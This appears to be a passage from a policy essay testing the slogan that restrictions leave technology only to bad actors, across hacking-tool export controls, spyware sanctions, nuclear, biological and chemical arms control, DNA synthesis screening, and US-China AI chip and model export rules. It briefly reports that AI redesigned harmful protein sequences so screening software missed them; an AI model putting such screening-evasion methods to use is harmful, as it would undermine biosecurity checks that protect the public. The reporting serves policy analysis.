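The American rule of October 2021 created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets companies send the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception excludes embargoed countries and most government customers in a longer list of countries that includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. For countries such as China and Russia, it also excludes many private customers, unless the purpose is to report a flaw or respond to an attack. Nobody may use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the buyer will break into a system without its owner's permission. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis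 & Rosenberg.

The 2015 American draft never took effect, so most of the harm that critics described in the United States was a forecast. Europe is a better test because the original entry took effect there in 2015, but Moussouris's article names no European team that had to wait for a licence during WannaCry. A clearer example comes from Japan, where Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a Tokyo phone-hacking contest in 2015 because the Japanese version of the controls was legally difficult to comply with. Manufacturers learn about the flaws used to win such contests and fix them.

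### What happened to the spyware companies

In theory, spyware is easier to control than encryption. Anderson points out that a government that buys spyware usually depends on the seller for installation, updates and support. The seller can therefore keep track of its customers and is less likely to lose control of the product through resale. This makes commercial spyware more like a hosted AI model than like PGP.

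Both companies in Anderson's paper, Hacking Team and FinFisher, ran into trouble. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, after a leak of its emails exposed its customers, and the company changed owners in 2019. FinFisher's companies filed for insolvency in 2022. In 2023, Munich prosecutors charged four former managers with selling spyware to Turkey without the licence that European rules had required since 2015. The entry therefore helped somewhat against the sellers it was written to control, although the leak probably hurt Hacking Team more.

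But a licensing rule stops a sale only if the government wants to stop it. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its law adopts the Wassenaar lists automatically, according to Hinck. NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, a program that can read a phone's messages and switch on its camera. NSO said it exported to 45 countries. Israel required licences for those exports and granted them.

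Buyers also had other suppliers. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 connected entities in 42 countries, though many were investors and individuals rather than spyware makers.

### Sanctions on named companies

In November 2021, two weeks after publishing its rule on hacking tools, the Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List. The listing requires American suppliers to get the government's permission before sending NSO components or technology. TRT World's *US adds Israeli spyware company NSO Group to trade blacklist* reports that the department also listed another Israeli company, Candiru, and firms from Singapore and Russia. NSO replied that its products prevented terrorism and crime.

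Restricting exports to a list of named parties avoids most of the problems with defining "intrusion software". A researcher reporting a flaw to a phone manufacturer doesn't need to know what the term covers, as long as the manufacturer isn't on the list.

NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024 in a campaign to reverse the restrictions, according to *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). American investors bought the company in 2025, and that November it named David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel and friend of President Trump, as its chairman. Friedman promised to use his ties to the administration to rebuild the business in the United States, but NSO was still on the list in March 2026. WhatsApp had also sued the company for hacking users' phones.

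Candiru changed its name to Saito Tech and spent three years lobbying to be taken off the list. *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that an American firm, Integrity Partners, acquired it for $30 million in April 2025 in a deal meant to "bypass US sanctions". Another Israeli company, Paragon, stayed off the list and presented itself as an ethical supplier. An American private equity company bought it in late 2024, and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement became a customer. In early 2025 Paragon was caught up in a scandal over the targeting of journalists and activists in Italy, and it cut off its Italian customers.

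These companies were more likely to change owners than to go out of business. Sanctions seem to have hurt companies known to supply spyware to abusive governments, without doing much to reduce demand. Sanctions also reach only companies that officials have identified and are willing to punish, whereas export controls on tools apply even to companies nobody has heard of yet. The two measures work better together, provided the export controls don't restrict researchers.

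The slogan fits the 2013 wording better than it fits export controls on hacking tools in general. That wording defined the controlled tools by technique, which put researchers at legal risk while governments kept buying spyware from licensed suppliers. Negotiators later removed much of that risk without exempting the spyware companies, so a rule did not have to harm defenders as much as it did. Moussouris, who sees the same mistake in the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, called the 2017 agreement a victory "not of perfection, but of progress". The agreement came four years after the original entry, and American exporters waited almost four more years for a rule based on it.

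## Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons: bans that held and a ban that was broken

Spyware customers who lost one supplier could usually find another, but nobody will openly sell the main ingredient of a nuclear weapon to a government that wants to build one. The bad actors here are hostile governments and terrorist groups. The defenders are governments that want to deter or survive an attack, and the doctors and biologists who study dangerous organisms to treat disease.

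### Why fissile material is a chokepoint

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium, to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Fuel for most nuclear power stations contains 3–5%, and weapons material usually about 90%. Ordinary chemistry can't separate uranium-235 from the rest, so an enrichment plant has to sort atoms that differ in weight by about 1%. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive used fuel.

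The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. Making that much took enormous plants. During the Second World War, the United States spent more than 80% of the Manhattan Project's budget on Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two sites that produced the material, and about 4% on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

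Designing a nuclear bomb turned out to be easier than getting the material for it. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California hired physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had seen no secret documents, and asked them to design a bomb from published sources. In under three years they had a design that weapons experts considered credible. They still needed plutonium to build it, whereas a programmer who got that far with a cipher in the 1990s could have started using it.

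The plants are also hard to hide. IAEA inspectors weigh and seal nuclear material, install cameras, and wipe surfaces for specks of enriched uranium that can stay there for years. Satellites photograph construction sites. But modern enrichment plants, which use fast-spinning centrifuges, are smaller than the wartime ones and need much less electricity. Iran kept its plant at Natanz secret until an opposition group revealed it in 2002, and in 2009 Western governments exposed another, dug into a mountain near Qom. Neither plant had begun enriching uranium when it was exposed.

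### Kennedy's forecast and the number of nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Time, *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*). More than sixty years later, *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

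Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban treaty at the time and had reason to stress the danger, so his forecast may have been too high. Historians have found about thirty governments that at least explored building a bomb, which is a better number for comparison. Ten succeeded, and one, South Africa, later dismantled its six weapons.

The main rule on nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which lets the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals. The other members promise not to build nuclear weapons, accept inspections, and get help with civilian nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so they did not violate it. The word "only" in the slogan doesn't fit well here, because the governments that wrote the treaty exempted themselves.

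Export controls developed after the treaty, partly in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on a list of equipment they would sell only under certain conditions.

### A. Q. Khan and North Korea

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, found a way around such export lists. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of a European enrichment firm, and he took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Pakistan bought many of the parts legally from European companies, because the lists did not yet cover them. Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998. By then Khan was selling centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using workshops and middlemen in several countries.

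Khan's network shows that the parts of an enrichment plant are harder to control than the enriched uranium it makes. Engineering firms in many countries can machine a metal tube, and some will do so without checking what it is for. But Khan's customers still had to make the parts work together. Libya ordered components for about 10,000 centrifuges but never got a working enrichment plant. In October 2003 American and British officials arranged for a ship carrying some of the components to be stopped on its way there, and two months later Libya gave up the programme.

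North Korea succeeded in building a nuclear weapon. It joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. It froze its reactor under a 1994 agreement with the United States, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, and tested a weapon in 2006. Inspection worked in the sense that other governments knew roughly what was happening, but they failed to agree on anything that would stop it. A war would have exposed Seoul to fire from thousands of North Korean guns.

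South Korea and Japan kept to the treaty and now live beside North Korea, which did not and has nuclear weapons. This is close to what the slogan predicts. Both countries rely on an American promise to defend them, but many South Koreans evidently doubt that it is enough, since polls often find that around 70% of them want their country to have its own bomb.

Ukraine had less protection. In 1994 it agreed to hand over the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022, and many Ukrainians regret the bargain. Ukraine could not easily have launched the missiles, because Moscow held the codes, but it had the engineers and material to gain that ability eventually.

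### What else kept the number down

Controls on materials explain only part of the result. West Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons but had American protection. Sweden studied a bomb for about two decades and dropped the idea in the 1960s, partly because it would have taken money from its other forces.

The United States also pressed friendly governments. In the mid-1970s it persuaded South Korea to cancel the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. In 1988, after a Taiwanese scientist working for the CIA had revealed details of Taiwan's secret programme, it made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, argued in a 2014 paper that American sanctions look ineffective because most of their successes are invisible. Countries that depend on the United States mostly don't start a weapons programme, so the countries that do are mostly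 those with little American trade or aid to lose.

Fissile material was scarce, which gave this diplomacy time to work. If a government could get a bomb as easily as people could download PGP, its allies would usually learn of its decision to get one too late to change it.

### The biological weapons ban that the Soviet Union broke

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, forbade its members to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents.

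The Soviet Union also secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s, Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made some real medicines and vaccines, ran weapons laboratories and factories alongside the army's own. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and said Biopreparat had employed more than 30,000 people.

In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the places lay in a line downwind of a military plant, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts. Western governments had been suspicious since 1980 but did not grasp the size of the programme until another Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin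 admitted to the programme in 1992.

So for almost twenty years the slogan described the two superpowers exactly. Three of the argument's four premises were true: the Soviet Union ignored the ban, it could make biological weapons itself and had a great many, and the United States obeyed the ban and had none.

The fourth premise, that the law-abiding side needed the weapon for its defence, was mostly false. Countries protect people from anthrax with vaccines, antibiotics and early detection, all of which the convention lets them research. A stock of anthrax adds nothing to that protection. The United States could also threaten to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. William Safire, a speechwriter for Nixon, remembered him saying that this made germ weapons pointless as a deterrent.

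Nixon's advisers also thought the weapons had little military use. The weapons take days to make anyone ill, a change of wind can ruin an attack, and a contagious disease may spread to the attacker's own troops. A cheap weapon of mass killing would also help poor countries more than rich ones, so the United States stood to gain if everyone came to regard it as unacceptable. Soviet planners evidently saw more military value in the weapons, since they funded the programme for two decades. Alibek described plans to use them in an all-out war, when the nuclear threat would no longer have restrained anyone.

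Trusting the treaty did leave the United States more vulnerable. It ended routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, while the Soviet Union was producing the virus as a weapon, and it planned its medical defences for years without knowing what they might face. A country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would have been worse off, because it would have had no comparable way to deter an attack. But the United States needed better intelligence and more vaccine, and keeping its own germ weapons would have provided neither.

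The Soviet programme also harmed Soviet citizens at Sverdlovsk. Even permitted defensive work can harm the country doing it. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 Americans and killed five, Hindustan Times reports. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. A later review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the genetic evidence was not conclusive.

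### Aum Shinrikyo's nerve agent

On 20 March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Aum is the best test of how far a rich private group can get without government support.

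The sect first tried biological weapons and failed. In 1990 it sprayed what it believed was botulinum toxin from trucks near American bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament, and nobody noticed. In 1993 it released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Residents complained of a smell and some pets and birds died, but no people were hurt, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*.

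Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, studied these programmes with the help of interviews with members in prison. When the study came out, Richard Danzig explained why the chemists had done better than the biologists. A trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", as CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that published the study.)

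Even the sect's chemical weapons work fell short of its plans. The sect reportedly spent about $30 million on a plant meant to make sarin by the tonne, but the plant leaked, made its workers ill and never reached full production. A smaller batch killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. After a newspaper reported on New Year's Day 1995 that police had found chemical traces near the sect's compound, its leaders had most of their stock destroyed. The Tokyo attackers used an impure batch made in a hurry and had no good way of spreading it.

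The difficulty and mess of making sarin, rather than regulation, limited the attack's death toll. Japan had no law against making sarin until a month after the attack, and Aum bought its chemicals through companies it had set up for the purpose. Police were also wary of investigating a religious organisation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, added inspections of chemical plants and controls on the trade in ingredients, but it has not stopped every government. Syria joined in 2013 and used sarin again in 2017, and international inspectors found it responsible.

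### Controls on chemical ingredients

Chemical attacks by private groups are too rare to show statistically whether controls on ingredients work, but illegal drugs provide more data. Methamphetamine is made from chemicals called precursors, which for years its American producers got from the same suppliers as the makers of cold medicine.

In 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that may have been providing more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia measured the effects in California in a 2009 paper in the American Economic Review. The price tripled, and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by half, and admissions for drug treatment fell by 35%. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and most of the other measures had nearly done so within eighteen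 months. Property and violent crime did not change much.

A 2005 federal law went further by putting the cold medicine pseudoephedrine behind the pharmacy counter and limiting how much each customer could buy. Police found almost 24,000 methamphetamine laboratories and dump sites in 2004 and about 7,000 in 2007. By 2010 the number had risen to around 15,000, because producers had learned to cook small batches and paid groups of people to buy the legal limit at one pharmacy after another. Meanwhile, Mexican traffickers took over most of the market. When Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine too, they switched to other ingredients, and the drug eventually became purer and cheaper than before.

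People with colds were also worse off, because many manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine so that shops could keep their products on open shelves. In 2023 a panel of advisers to the Food and Drug Administration concluded unanimously that phenylephrine taken by mouth does not clear a blocked nose.

These results fit the slogan better than the nuclear ones, but we should be careful about applying them to weapons. Drug producers sell to millions of regular customers, and the profits pay for new suppliers and new methods. A terrorist group has no such income and may attract the police each time it tries to buy. But it needs only one batch, so it can wait for a shortage to pass.

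### How suppliers screen orders for DNA

Biologists rarely build long stretches of DNA themselves. They type the sequence they want into a supplier's website and receive it by post. In 2006 a reporter from The Guardian had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, and three years later five large suppliers formed a consortium with a common procedure for checking orders, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). (EBRC is an American engineering-biology research group.)

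A supplier that screens does roughly the following:

1. It verifies the customer's identity.
2. It compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
3. If there is a match, it asks who the customer works for and what the DNA is for.
4. It fills the order, refuses it, or reports it to the authorities.

A legitimate smallpox researcher can still get the DNA after answering some questions, so screening is very different from a ban. It also burdens defenders much less than the 2013 wording on hacking tools did.

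*How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, calls synthetic DNA the best chokepoint on the way to a biological weapon, because almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen needs it and a few suppliers and countries dominate the market for complex genes. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, describes the gene-synthesis market as fragmented and competitive, with the United States holding 55% of it. Both descriptions may be right, since many companies can make short pieces of DNA and fewer can make long ones.

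ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that one lax DNA supplier can defeat screening everywhere else, and reports that China has about 34% of the world's suppliers. But the Institute for Progress estimates that screening by about 80% of suppliers would still reduce the risk meaningfully, as long as customers can't tell which ones screen.

A simple calculation shows why the secrecy matters. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, screening always works, and a buyer needs to place three orders with suppliers picked at random. The chance that all three orders escape screening is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if the buyer knows of one supplier that doesn't screen, he can send all three orders there, and the chance rises to 100%. The estimate therefore depends on whether bad actors share information, as Chicago's gun buyers and Europe's drug traffickers did all the time.

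### The American rules in 2026

The US government's first guidance on screening, published in 2010, was voluntary. A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that suppliers were supposed to check sequences of 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) or longer from April 2025, and sequences as short as 50 from October 2026. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late.

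The new U.S. DNA screening policy requires scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns against weapons of mass destruction. Suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years, and check every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software tested by NIST, the federal standards institute. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

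The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA. New ones must block any job that approved screening software has not cleared, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that machines already in use are a gap, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy the old machines back but doesn't compel them to. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could split an order among several suppliers. NIST may also lack the money to do everything the policy requires of it.

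The largest gap is privately funded work. *A risk-based framework* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and a terrorist is unlikely to use federal funding either. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but suppliers with only privately funded customers have little reason to.

In DNA synthesis, the slogan's complaint that rules put responsible people at a disadvantage has become an argument for regulation. Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier that screens, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that checks cost money and delay orders, and that companies that skip them may win the business. A voluntary system therefore puts responsible suppliers at a disadvantage, which a compulsory one would remove. In June 2026 researchers, technologists and former White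 House officials asked for mandatory screening in an open letter published by GEN (2026). ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were among those arguing for it. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the rules beyond federally funded customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that such a law might also influence foreign suppliers that want American customers.

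The screening software will need regular updates. According to Hindustan Times, a study published in Science in October 2025 reported that AI could redesign the sequences of some harmful proteins so that the software missed them. The researchers tested this only on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies had distributed fixes before the paper appeared.

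### Features that made control possible

The cases differ in how hard the technology was to get and in how badly lawful people needed it:

| Case | Scarce material | Visible plant | Few suppliers | Lawful need for the restricted item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Usually | For the material, less so for plant parts | As a deterrent, for states without a reliable ally |
| State biological weapons | No | No | No | Very little |
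| Nerve agents made by a small group | Partly | Yes, once it leaked | No | None |
| Methamphetamine ingredients | Partly | Rarely | Yes, until producers found others | Cold medicine |
| Synthetic DNA | No | No | For long sequences | Large, but screening leaves most of it intact |

The first three features determine whether bad actors can get the technology despite a ban, and the last determines whether a ban leaves defenders exposed. The slogan's conclusion can fail if bad actors cannot get the technology or if defenders are not left exposed without it. The Biological Weapons Convention had none of the first three features and failed to restrain the Soviet Union, but the United States lost little by obeying it. Nuclear controls rest mainly on the first three, which also make computing hardware a plausible chokepoint for AI.

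None of these features is permanent. Centrifuges made enrichment plants easier to hide, and benchtop machines are moving DNA synthesis from suppliers' factories to customers' laboratories. A government that relies on a chokepoint has to keep checking that it still exists. The new American rule on synthesisers is meant to build a check into the machines before too many laboratories own one.

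## Rival states: calls to slow AI and export controls on AI chips

Opponents of slowing down AI fear that if the United States holds its developers back, China will carry on and overtake it. That would leave the United States in a position like that of South Korea, which gave up its plans for nuclear weapons and now borders a nuclear-armed North Korea. In this version of the argument, the bad actor is a rival government, and the defender is a country that would use advanced AI to protect itself from that government.

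The slogan applies directly to a pause or a limit on the speed of AI development, because either would restrict the country's own developers. Export controls on AI chips restrict the rival instead, and Americans lose little from them except sales. The two policies are connected, because a country that can hold its rival back risks less by slowing down.

### From Bill Joy to the pacing debate of 2026

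In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired. He thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could let small groups cause enormous harm, and proposed that humanity "relinquish" the most dangerous research. He cited the renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent, although Russian president Boris Yeltsin had admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty banning them.

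The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that giving up whole fields of research would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with less responsible people, such as terrorists. He accepted narrower limits, for instance on machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment.

By 2023, opponents of slowing AI development expected Chinese developers to carry on regardless. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that a pause would simply benefit China, and John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made the same objection.

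The letter had asked for a publicly verifiable pause that included "all key actors", so the objection was partly to something it had not proposed. But its organisers had no way to make Chinese or even American companies join. No leading developer announced a pause in response. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had set up a new AI company earlier that month.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic only to the outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. But CBS News quoted President Trump that month as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

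After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reported that the two sides were making progress on the channel in October. The channel could stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not show whether either side was slowing its AI development.

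### The race as a game

Game theory shows what the race argument assumes. Suppose the United States and China can each either restrain their AI developers or let them race. Each cell below gives the value of the outcome to the United States, then to China. The numbers are invented.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

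If China restrains its developers, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice. So both race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the race argument is correct in it because a country that slows down alone only makes itself worse off.

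The argument depends on winning being worth 4. A country that hurries may build a system it can't control, which could harm both sides. If this risk lowers the value of winning to 2, a country does better to hold back when its rival does, since mutual restraint is worth 3. Racing is still the best reply to racing. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. With these numbers, a country does better on average by holding back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

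If a race between two hurried developers is dangerous enough, its value may fall below 0. A country then does better by holding back even when its rival races, because a second racer adds more danger than protection. Amodei and Trump could accept the same logic and still reach different conclusions if they disagree about how likely an accident is and how bad it would be.

Verification can make an agreement stable even when winning is still worth 4. Suppose each side has a chance *q* of noticing a breach early enough to catch up, and would then race too, leaving both with 1. Cheating against a rival who keeps the agreement is then worth

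*4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q*

which is less than 3 if *q* is above one third. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch every breach. Each side still needs some trust, because a victim that notices too late gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival keeps its word, restraint pays when

*p > (1 − q) / 2q*

If inspectors would catch half of all breaches in time, a country needs to believe there is at least a 50% chance that its rival will comply. If they would catch 90%, a 6% chance is enough.

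Some information about a rival can be harmful, however. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, knowing how far the others have got can make the outcome more dangerous, because a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to skip precautions. An inspector can avoid some of this problem by reporting only whether each side is keeping to a limit.

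### "Mutually assured deregulation"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) criticizes the race argument without relying on trust between governments. He calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules now to win a lead it can use later. He argues that giving up the rules would fail even if national security were the only goal.

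His first reason is that the lead would not last. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. His second is that good rules slow development only slightly and can even help it. In a pilot of a voluntary American framework for managing AI risks, 67% of participants said it had streamlined their work, and financial start-ups that joined a "regulatory sandbox" raised 15% more money. His third is that deregulation makes a country less safe. He argues that it leaves disinformation unchecked in the near term, then makes biological weapons easier to build, and in the long run pushes governments to deploy systems they can't control.

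The evidence for the second point is weak, and neither example resembles a six-month pause. A sandbox lets selected companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed, so its success is little evidence of how strict rules would work. Companies that join a voluntary pilot are also likely to be those that expected to benefit.

The best reply to Abiri starts from the same narrow gap. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI may soon do AI research itself, which could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. He also thought that a country would have time to stop and fix a dangerous system if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two months ahead. On this view, each month matters more when the lead is small, and a rival's rapid catching up is a reason to guard secrets and chips more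 closely.

This is a good reply to proposals for a long unilateral pause. It is much weaker against a requirement to spend two weeks on testing, and most proposed rules are closer to that. The table above has only two choices, which makes every rule look like surrender. Abiri is right that many safety rules would delay companies too little to decide a race, even if he overstates the case that regulation speeds them up.

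### China's draft export ban

The race argument also assumes that China would leave its own developers free. The Straits Times reports in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) that Chinese developers already work under strict content controls and a licensing regime. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Six would be banned and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

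One of the banned items is AI that writes malicious code and changes it to escape detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains. So would the weights, source code and architecture of a large model that passes any one of three tests:

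- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

China's commerce ministry gave its reasons in a Q&A, reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could obtain AI attack tools and endanger national security and humanity's common security. It wanted to keep AI under human control and said the list was not aimed at any country. American officials make much the same case for controls.

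In January 2025 the ministry condemned new US restrictions on AI chips and model parameters as a misuse of export controls, in a statement carried by People's Daily Online (*China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports*, 2025). China's draft now uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as those restrictions, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

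The draft has wide exemptions. It does not cover technology that is already public, and developers who publish a restricted model's weights could get automatic approval. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through its developer's own service, but putting the model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export. A company might therefore need a full licence to install a model for one foreign customer, yet get automatic approval to publish it for everyone. This makes sense if Beijing wants to keep its open-weight industry growing, but it would not keep a published model from criminals.

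The proposal was not yet law in December. The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposed. Even so, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since October.

### Restraint by Chinese developers

Some companies changed their models before any ban took effect. On 24 October the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills, though it still planned to publish the weights. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes its aim of not releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If American models get better at hacking,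 that frontier will move, and Moonshot could release a more dangerous model and still meet its aim.

The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reported that Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November after filtering out training material on writing exploits, taking software apart and testing defences. Tencent kept material it considered defensive. Penetration testers need the skills taught in the material Tencent removed, so its choice hinders defenders in some of the same ways as the 2013 controls on hacking tools.

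Alibaba went further by launching Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, without open weights. Stan (2026) notes in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company had published the weights of earlier flagships. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, Alibaba promised smaller versions soon and said it had strengthened security.

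The companies' own statements are the main evidence that the new models are worse at hacking. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson that removing such material from training was a good but imperfect compromise. A user with the weights can also train the model further, and may be able to restore some of what the developer left out.

Revenue is another possible motive besides safety, since publishing weights wins users but gives up income. In August Alibaba was reportedly planning to take a share of what large companies earned from its next open-weight model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026). Keeping the weights private is a surer way to get paid. The draft rule is a less convincing explanation for Alibaba's decision, because publishing the weights would qualify for automatic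 approval.

Beijing has strategic reasons too. In 2020, China added content-recommendation technology to the same control list while the first Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok's American business. Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020) quoted a Chinese trade expert who said TikTok's owner should consider halting the sale talks. The 2026 registration rules also cover transfers of control over Chinese technology to foreigners, such as Meta's 2025 agreement to buy the start-up Manus, which Beijing had reversed. The HK01 commentary *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026) describes the new list as leverage against American chip controls.

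China does regulate AI, and officials and companies there worry about some of the same dangers as Americans do. But its measures limit only what leaves the country and the hacking knowledge in a few models. None of them prevents Chinese developers from building more capable models as fast as they can, or the Chinese state from using the banned tools. The measures weaken the claim that Beijing will never accept a limit, but they don't show that it would agree to slow AI development.

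### Why chips are a chokepoint

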